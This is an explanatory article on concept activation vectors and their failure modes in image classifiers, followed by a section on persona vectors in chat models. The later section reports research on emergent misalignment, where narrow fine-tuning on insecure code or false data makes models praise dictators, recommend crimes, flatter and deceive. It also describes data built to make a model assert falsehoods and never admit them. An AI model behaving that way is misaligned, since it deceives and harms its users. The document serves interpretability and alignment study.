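This is good evidence against relying on those saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because no participant saw TCAV scores. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people given the scores "almost always" picked the right answer, but the 2018 paper reports no such test. In any case, people could easily see which concept scored higher, whether or not the scores were correct.

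A harder test of the same kind gave weaker results. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four signs that doctors look for in skin lesions, such as a network of pigment. For each sign, they paired training images that differed greatly in that sign but hardly at all in six others, so the classifiers had little else to learn from. They checked whether TCAV ranked the right sign first, with a significant score, in at least six of eight settings.

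TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for one ResNet-50 and all four vision transformers, a newer type of network than those in the 2018 experiments. Rahman and colleagues also used an image generator to make versions of a lesion with more or less of each sign, and measured how the classifier's output changed. This second method identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers.

They attribute part of TCAV's weakness to the final layers they tested, where a score can only be 0 or 1. With its default settings, Captum's version gave scores of exactly 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases and passed for none of the three classifiers. Their own version of TCAV differs somewhat from the original, so these figures apply to particular implementations and layers. Still, signs that often occur together on real skin are much closer than captions to what a doctor would want to test.

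### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as *microaneurysms* (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment.

For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an unrelated sign had a low score. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. This suggests that the network grades many level 1 eyes as level 2 because it may respond to signs of level 2 when it should not. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to put less emphasis on that kind of aneurysm for level 1.

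The method was designed for this kind of use, but the evidence is limited. Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor and matched the score to an error they already knew about. They did not test whether reducing the network's response to the sign made the error less common.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a similar study on public data. Their DenseNet-121 network graded 81% of test images correctly. For each of six signs, they used 45 images with the sign and 20 different sets of 45 without it. They balanced the other signs between the images with and without it, to make the CAV for one sign less likely to pick up another. They then computed TCAV scores on 50 test images from each level.

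The scores mostly agreed with the grading rules. Microaneurysms ranked first for level 1, and the growth of new blood vessels ranked first for level 4, the only level where it occurs. The exception was level 2, where the top sign was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 images did contain these vessels. They think the high score partly explains why the network also graded several level 3 images as level 2.

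In both studies, an unexpected TCAV score coincided with confusion between neighboring grades, so TCAV is useful for generating hypotheses about errors. Agreement between the scores and the grading rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers would find it convincing even if the network reached the right grades in some other way.

### The cost of a concept test

TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it, but the analyst needs access to the network's activations and gradients. Each photograph of the tested class requires one forward pass through the network and one partial backward pass. The gradients don't depend on the concept, so the analyst can save and reuse them for every CAV at that layer. Testing 500 CAVs on 50 zebra photographs requires 50 gradients and 25,000 dot products, and the dot products take very little time.

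Training the classifiers can take most of the computation. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average of 44.7 seconds per CAV on Inception v3, so 500 runs for one concept in one layer would take about six hours. On a newer network with larger layers, one CAV took five minutes.

They avoid training a classifier by taking the direction from the average activations of all the pictures to the average activations of the concept pictures. When the concept and random sets are the same size, this is also the direction from the random average to the concept average, which was (0.8, 0.6) in the two-neuron case. Computing it takes 0.4 seconds on Inception v3, so 500 runs take a little over three minutes.

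In theory, the shortcut and the classifier give the same direction if both sets of activations form round clouds of the same size. Real activations don't form such clouds, but on Inception v3 the two directions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The shortcut also separated concept pictures from random ones about as accurately as the classifier did.

Each concept needs only a modest number of pictures. Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept for dumbbells, while Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, because the accuracy of their CAVs stayed high with more pictures than that. This accuracy measures how well a CAV separates the pictures, and a larger set won't help if the pictures illustrate the wrong thing.

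People still have to choose and label those pictures. For stripes, an image search is enough. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) calls the need for manual labels the main limitation of concept methods in medicine, since clinicians may have to provide them. Storås and Sundgaard combined four datasets, but only one had labels for new blood vessels, and just 49 of its 1,842 images showed them. However, they found that whole images worked as well as images cropped around the sign, which saves some work.

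A larger problem is that TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks of. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the main one remains undiscovered. They describe a *completeness score* for a whole set of concepts. To compute it, an analyst measures how far each input's activations lie along each CAV, trains a second network to rebuild the activations from those numbers alone, and passes the result through the rest of the original network. The score is

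$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rebuilt activations}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the original network}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

If the network's accuracy is 90% with its original activations and 70% with the rebuilt ones, and guessing gives 50%, the concepts have a completeness of 0.5.

Missing one concept can greatly lower the completeness score. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes-or-no features is present. All the features together have a completeness of 1, but if we leave out any one, the rest are no better than guessing and the completeness falls to 0. An analyst can tell from a low score that something is missing, but someone still has to work out what it is and find pictures of it.

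## How concept scores go wrong

A TCAV score can mislead even when the analyst tests the right concept. The analyst estimates the CAV from a limited set of pictures, and part of the error is noise, which shrinks as the set grows. The rest comes from what the pictures show, how the analyst computes the direction and which layer they pick. These errors can persist as the set grows, in which case the extra pictures only make a wrong score look more certain.

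### Noise from the random pictures

Each new random set gives a new CAV, even when the concept pictures stay the same. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that the variance of these CAVs falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, for logistic regression and several other ways of computing a CAV. Ten times as many random pictures therefore cut the variance about tenfold and the typical error about threefold. Their experiments, with $N$ between 10 and 300, showed the same pattern in networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

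The sensitivity of a single photograph becomes steadier at the same rate, because it is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient. But in many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then leveled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs with a sensitivity at or near zero, whose sign can flip after a tiny change in the CAV. Suppose that 60 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 20 have a sensitivity of exactly zero along the direction that the CAVs approach as $N$ grows. If those last 20 flip together, the score is 0.6 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the other half, however large the random set is. Exact zeros should be rare in a real network, so the variance would probably start to fall again at much larger $N$.

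Averaging the score over several runs is a more reliable way to stabilize it, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In the zebra case, 25 runs reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed number of random pictures into many sets of moderate size. For a stable direction, which is useful for removing a bias from a network, they recommend using one large random set and computing the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the concept set and the random set. This way of computing the CAV gave the most stable result for a given amount of computation in their comparison on tabular data.

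When the sets are small, averaging many runs can give a steady score that is still too close to 0.5. If a photograph's sensitivity is 1 along the limiting direction and the noise from the random set has a standard deviation of 2, the measured sensitivity is positive in only 69% of runs. With a hundred times as many random pictures per run, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the sensitivity is positive in practically every run. An analyst can check for this bias by doubling the size of the sets and seeing whether the average moves.

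### The pictures that lack the concept

With enough random pictures the CAV settles on a direction, but that direction depends on where the random pictures come from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the dependence for CAVs computed from averages. If the activations of the concept pictures have mean $\mu_c$ and those of the other pictures have mean $\mu_0$, the expected CAV is

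$$\mu_c-\mu_0.$$

Any shift in the average of the non-concept pictures moves the CAV by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the striped pictures averaged (5, 4) and "striped" scored 0.75. If the network and the striped pictures stayed the same but the comparison pictures averaged (6, 4) instead of (1, 1), the CAV would be (−1, 0). The four zebra photographs would then have sensitivities of −1, −0.5, −2 and 1, and the score would drop to 0.25.

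As a worst case, Schnoor and colleagues manipulated a CAV in a ResNet-18 to shift the sensitivities of three classes in directions they had chosen. Such manipulation is a concern when the person reporting a score has an interest in the result, but the example doesn't show how much ordinary choices affect scores.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compared two ordinary ways to choose the comparison images for a CAV. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and trained CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 images of each sign. With random comparison images, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With images that experts had labeled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each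 other than to any other CAV, a pattern that disappeared with random images. Nicolson and colleagues think the similarity arose because opposite signs shared the same "absent" images, so both CAVs pointed away from those images.

The TCAV scores alone did not reveal the problem. With either comparison set, many of the scores were consistent across layers, and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs for the medical signs could give meaningful scores. They could tell only because they had also checked the CAVs' accuracy and similarity to one another.

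### The dataset behind the concept

The choice of concept pictures also matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs on a scene-classifying network for the same 32 concepts, using two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with average scores of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where unrelated directions would have about 0, and for "rock" the similarity was −0.02.

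Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A classifier for "rock" can use anything that tends to appear with rocks in its collection. The researchers recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

The study did not compare TCAV scores between the collections, so the low similarity shows that scores could differ, but not how often they do. Results did differ between the collections with a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

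Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. Bathrooms, for example, were easier to detect than toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs or screen doors. If a network can barely recognize a screen door, it is unlikely to recognize bathrooms by their screen doors, so they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scene network was trained directly on the classes, while the concepts were detected only with a linear classifier on another network's features.

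### Separating a concept and finding its direction

Two accurate CAVs can point in different directions because a classifier can separate two sets of activations without finding how the concept changes them. Suppose lighting adds the same random amount, either 3 or −3, to two neurons, and stripes add 1 to the first neuron only. Striped pictures then give (4, 3) or (−2, −3), and plain pictures give (3, 3) or (−3, −3). The first neuron alone can't separate striped pictures from plain ones, but the first neuron minus the second is 1 for every striped picture and 0 for every plain one, so the best separating direction is (0.71, −0.71).

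The classifier's direction can reverse a TCAV score. If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2) for every photograph, adding stripes raises the logit at a rate of 1. But the derivative along the classifier's direction is 0.71 − 1.41, or about −0.71, so the score is 0 when it should be 1.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, worked out a more general case. Let the concept change only the first neuron. Let the shared noise have variance 1 and lie along the direction $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$, and give each neuron some noise of its own with variance $\sigma^2$. Relative to the first neuron, the weight that best separates the two sets gives the second neuron

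$$-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau$ at 45 degrees and $\sigma^2=0.1$, this is −0.83. The number of pictures doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger sample won't correct the tilt.

Their alternative, the *pattern-based CAV*, predicts each neuron's activation from the concept label, instead of predicting the label from the activations. With $t=1$ for concept pictures and $t=0$ for the others, it is

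$$v=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)},$$

which equals the difference between the two average activations. In the lighting example the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0), as it should be. Schnoor and colleagues show that it differs only in length from the shortcut that Schmalwasser and colleagues proposed to save computation, so that shortcut has the same advantage.

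Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on three image datasets in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. They took the resulting change in activations as the concept's true direction. The pattern-based CAV was closer to this direction in every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network. The test favors this method because a difference of averages estimates almost the same quantity as the average of those changes. But a directional derivative requires exactly that direction. The classifier's CAV was still better at detecting whether a concept was present.

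The difference also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to use the timestamp as a shortcut for melanoma, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, and to 54% at best with a classifier's CAV. In ResNet-18, that share hardly fell with either CAV. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on images that all had the timestamp, but dropped from 84% to 76% on clean images.

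Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this penalty, called RR-ClArC, with other repair methods under harsher conditions. Another of the methods, P-ClArC, also uses a pattern-based CAV. It replaces each image's activation along the CAV with the average for images without the spurious cue. If $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of those images, the new activations are

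$$a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v.$$

Most of their datasets had only 800 training images. In one version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images, which left eight exceptions in each class. The CAV has to come from images of a single class, because otherwise the difference between the two averages would include the difference between the classes. One of the averages was therefore computed from only eight images.

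Methods based on explanations, including the two with CAVs, generally did better than the two standard alternatives, but the most consistent method did not use CAVs. It alters images until the network changes its answer, has a person or a second model label the results, and adds the images whose true class has not changed to the training data. Delzer and Bender also found that the CAV methods depend on knowing which images contain the cue, and that automatic labeling worked poorly for complex features. Having only two exceptions per class for validation was too few to choose settings reliably.

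### Layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's CAVs in two layers consistent if a step along the first has the same effect as a step along the second. If $f$ computes the later layer's activations from the earlier ones, this means

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

for every input. They proved that this requires $f$ to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step of $v_1$. A real network is unlikely to meet that condition, so CAVs from different layers generally test somewhat different versions of a concept.

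To see how often this changes a conclusion, they built Elements, a synthetic dataset of images with several small objects. They controlled each object's color, shape, texture and position, and defined the classes by these properties, so they knew which concepts an accurate network must use. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the shape CAVs were over 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

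Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers as $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. This equals 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, so layers usually agreed. But for 23% of the pairs of concept and class in Elements, and 14% in the photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They recommend testing several layers, but agreement is only a weak check because the unreliable melanoma CAVs also gave consistent scores.

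A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. In a convolutional network, the combined size of the CAV's numbers at a position shows how much that position contributes to the sensitivity. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on pictures with the concept only on the left, the CAVs were close to zero on the right. This dependence on position can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", left-sided CAVs for stripes scored high and right-sided ones often did no better than random, correctly showing that the network's response also depended on position.

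A CAV that varies with position in the image is a problem when the analyst doesn't notice it. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders around the image was concentrated at the top. Randomly flipping the images before training made the CAVs more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, but the dark-border CAV remained lopsided. Nicolson and colleagues suggest mapping a CAV's size at each position before relying on its score.

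### Concepts that occur together

Suppose a network uses only concept A, so that the gradient of its output equals A's CAV, (1, 0), on every input. Suppose also that B's CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with A's. The sensitivity to B is then 0.6 on every input, so B's TCAV score is 1, the same as A's, even though the network doesn't use B. The significance test won't detect this, because the score is the same in every run. Since the score ignores the size of the sensitivity, even a cosine of 0.01 would give B a score of 1.

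Whether the score is wrong depends on where the overlap comes from. If adding only B to a picture moved the activations along (0.6, 0.8), the output would rise, and the network would be responding to B. The score misleads if B's CAV overlaps with A's only because most pictures of B also show A. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV *entangled* when it also represents another concept.

Networks were trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, color and shape were unrelated. In the second, only triangles were red, but not all triangles were red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version and slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes"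 and "triangle" scored high in the first version. In the second, "red" also scored high, even though the class does not depend on color.

Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly recognized all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This shows that the network doesn't require red. It could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would be reasonable when only triangles are red.

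They advise comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting a high score. When two CAVs overlap, new pictures that separate the concepts, such as red squares, can help. This conflicts with the advice to use pictures that resemble the training data, because pictures that resemble the data also contain its correlations. Subtracting the shared part does not always work either. If the network uses A, removing A's part from B's CAV leaves (0, 0.8), and the sensitivity to B correctly becomes zero. But if the network used B instead, the same subtraction would wrongly leave A with a score of 1.

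### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address this problem by scoring all the concepts at once. They need a set of images with labels for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. Their method then divides up the variance of a layer's activations:

1. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. The outcome counts as one of the concepts.
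2. Remove both mixes from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds very little.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by weight and add them to a regression one at a time. Credit each with only the variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs, and report the rest of the variance as unexplained.

Suppose concepts A and B each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and an activation equals A. B alone explains 36% of the activation's variance, but ICON ranks A first because it has the larger weight, so A gets all the credit. If the activation is instead A plus half of B, A gets 91% and B gets 9%, because ICON assigns all the shared variance to A. We cannot calculate which concept the shared variance belongs to. Rane and colleagues assign it to the stronger one to avoid false alarms, so ICON can understate a weaker concept that the network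 uses.

The first test of ICON used simulated images for which each concept's true importance was known. The error scale runs from 0, for exact agreement, to 1. In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression measure was slightly more accurate. ICON is clearly better in the internal layers, but it still assigns a fair amount of importance to the wrong concepts.

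Rane and colleagues also tested a skin-cancer network whose training images never contained a particular artifact, the round black frame of a microscope lens, so the network couldn't have learned to use it. They added the artifact to the test images so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp, ICON again stayed below 1%, while pattern-based CAVs gave about 9% and classifier CAVs between 0.5% and 11%. A difference of averages removes noise unrelated to the concept, but it doesn't separate the concept from another that occurs with it. When they trained networks to use the microscope artifact, ICON's share for it rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43%.

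A network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also linked it to several health measures. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, although the balanced sample was also smaller, which could explain part of the drop.

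ICON's short lists may also be easier to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people online to identify concepts in pictures. Participants recognized 72% of the relevant concepts when the explanation used eight and 57% when it used 32. But ICON can miss concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and a large unexplained share could mean either that this happened or that a concept was missing from the set. ICON also measures association, so Rane and colleagues advise confirming its results with targeted tests.

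### What more data can fix

For a CAV computed from averages, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

$$\frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c}+\frac{\Sigma_0}{n_0},$$

where $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariances of the concept and non-concept activations, and $n_c$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of pictures. Take a direction in which both variances are 1, with 50 pictures of each kind. The CAV's variance along it is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. With 5,000 random pictures it falls to 0.0202, and further random pictures make almost no difference. The remaining noise comes from the concept pictures, which Wenkmann and Garreau held fixed, and reducing it takes more pictures that someone has chosen or labeled.

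More pictures from the same sources don't change the direction $\mu_c-\mu_0$ that the CAV settles on, so they can't correct for an unsuitable comparison set, the peculiarities of one dataset or two concepts that always appear together. Different pictures, such as images from a second source, mirrored copies or red squares, sometimes can. When neurons share noise, it helps to calculate the CAV differently, as the difference of averages. Disagreement between layers comes from the network itself, so neither more pictures nor different ones can be expected to remove it.

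## Character-trait directions in chat models

Building a CAV for "striped" requires collecting striped pictures, but a chat model can write its own examples of a character trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) if instructed to behave that way. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions used such examples to build *persona vectors*, directions in a language model's activations that correspond to character traits. Anthropic's own account of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes experiments on two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and did some experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

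### From a description to a direction

The procedure starts from the trait's name and a short description. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary for AI developers, describes how Chen and colleagues turned these into a vector:

1. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, for instance about how to treat animals.
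2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each instruction.
3. The researchers record one layer's activations for the responses that show the trait and for those that don't.
4. They average each set and subtract one average from the other.

In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the persona vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x),$$

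where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h(x)$ is the layer's average activation over the tokens of response $x$. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations average (5, 2) for sycophantic responses and (2, −2) for the others. Then $v$ is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

A persona vector is a difference of means, like a pattern-based CAV and unlike a classifier-based one, so noise that the two sets share doesn't change its direction. But any other consistent difference between the sets becomes part of the vector. If the evil responses are also shorter and blunter, the vector partly represents length and bluntness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as reckless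 and once after an instruction that describes the speaker as careful. Because the response is identical, its wording can't account for the difference in activations.

The interpretation of a trait vector also depends on the trait chosen as its opposite. Chen and colleagues compared evil responses with helpful ones. As with a relative CAV, a step along the resulting vector may have an effect because it adds evil or because it removes helpfulness.

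### Grading by a language model

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades texts against a rubric. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly each response showed a trait, from 0 to 100. Kowal and colleagues reused this grading method and averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.75 and 60 a probability of 0.25, the result is 75.

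Model judges can agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared their judge with GPT-4o on 678 responses. The two agreed on whether a response was misaligned 97.8% of the time, although a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 77.7% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt then graded 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 176 (88%). On a scale that corrects for chance, agreement was 0.94 between the two judges and 0.74 between the judge and the researchers. The two samples differed, which may explain part of the gap.

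Nadaf found that another judge used only about ten different values on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of responses scored below a cutoff of 30 then depends mostly on how often the judge gave one particular number, so small differences in such shares mean little.

### Steering

*Steering* adds a multiple of the vector to a layer's activations while the model generates its response:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\alpha v.$$

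When Chen and colleagues steered chat models with the evil vector, the models started to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

Steering is a stronger causal test than TCAV's directional derivative, which measures only how a single output number changes over a tiny step. Steering takes a larger step and lets the model write a whole response, in which each altered word can affect the next. The judge then grades the behavior directly.

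Steering can produce a trait even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. The added vector may push the activations further than they ever go in ordinary use, or it may produce the trait through a mechanism the model doesn't usually use. Researchers can test for this by taking a model that already shows the trait, removing the activations' component along the vector, and checking whether the trait fades.

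Chen and colleagues also subtracted the vector from models that had acquired a bad trait in fine-tuning. This weakened the trait but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtraction can push a model toward the opposite trait, so a weaker trait doesn't show that the model had been using the direction.

They had more success with the reverse, which they call *preventative steering*. They added the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterward. Their explanation is that the added vector already supplies the shift that training on the bad data would otherwise produce, so the parameters change less in that direction. The models kept their good behavior and lost little or nothing on MMLU.

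Not every trait responds to steering. Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait steerable if its score starts below 70 and steering raises it by at least 10 points, and natural if it starts at 70 or more and rises by no more than 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 natural, while in gpt-oss-20b 18 were steerable and 29 natural. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Natural traits have little room to rise, so steering can't show much about them.

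The procedure also requires the model to act out the trait. When the instruction contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the responses, so there were no responses to average. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits in conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, resisted steering even at high strengths.

### Emergent misalignment

Chen and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiments around *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. According to Nadaf, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same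 code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

The rate also depends on the data and the training method. Drake and Eberstadt counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. When they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after good advice. When they trained on insecure code, 0.3% of answers were misaligned if they trained all the parameters and 3.4% if they trained small LoRA adapters instead.

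Training data can worsen a model's character even when it doesn't look harmful. Models trained on one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, which contained math problems with mistaken solutions, became more evil and sycophantic and made up more facts.

One explanation is that the model already has a direction for a bad character and narrow fine-tuning strengthens it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found support for this in four models. Fine-tuning on bad data amplified learned features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

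### The projection difference

If fine-tuning strengthens a trait by moving activations along its vector, we may be able to predict the shift from the data before training. Chen and colleagues do this with the *projection difference*. For a prompt $x$ with training response $y$, they let the original model write its own response $y'$ and compute

$$\hat v\cdot\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right],$$

where $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1 and $a$ gives the activations for a response. Kowal and colleagues derive this as a rough approximation to an influence score. It needs no gradients, but the model has to write a response to every training prompt.

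With the sycophancy direction (0.6, 0.8), three training examples might give:

| Training response | Its activations | Activations of the model's own response | Projection of the training response | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flattering than the model's own | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Flattering, but the same as the model's own | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | 7.6 | 0 |
| Different in some other way | (6, −2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |

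The second response is the most flattering of the three, but the model would have written it anyway, so training on it would change little. The third differs a lot from the model's own response, but the difference is perpendicular to the vector. The average over the three examples is about 0.93.

*Toward Steering LLM Personality* reports that, across eight fine-tuning datasets, a trait increased more after training when this measure was higher. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, cite a "strong correlation" from the same work, but that correlation is between the trait and how far fine-tuning moved the activations along the vector. This is a less demanding result, because researchers can measure that movement only after training the model.

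Chen and colleagues also computed the projection difference for samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. To test the scores directly, they fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring samples, the lowest-scoring samples and random samples. Training on the high samples produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on the low samples typically produced less. The pattern persisted after an LLM judge removed samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the high samples were hard to recognize as a problem. For example, requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

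Villegas-Suarez and colleagues obtained mixed results with a closely related measure. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The data's projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors also rose with wrongness, so they would have been a useful warning sign of misalignment.

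In a second experiment, on 12 facts about current events, the projections did not predict which datasets would cause more misalignment. For each fact, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two datasets that taught the same false version. They generated one by telling the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by describing a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on all eight vectors tested. Both had higher projections than matched true data on the hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors, so the projections seem to reflect that the data were false, but not how much misalignment they would cause.

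That is still more than the two tested content filters detected, as neither flagged over 2.2% of any false dataset. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of matched true data rather than that of the model's own responses, so they did not test Chen and colleagues' exact formula.

### Different directions with similar effects

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction and steering on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with largely favorable results. In OLMo, vectors for some traits worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, although humor barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Vectors from the early model also steered the finished chat model, while random and shuffled vectors had almost no effect. Because activations differ in size between models, the researchers set the length of each steering step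 as a fraction of the typical activation length. If that length is 50, a strength of 0.1 means a step of length 5.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they steered the model toward the same traits. Successful steering with a vector therefore doesn't show that its direction is the model's only representation of a trait.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same thing when they varied prompt wording in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, using seven kinds of prompt. Vectors built from the same examples but different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their effects were similar in size.

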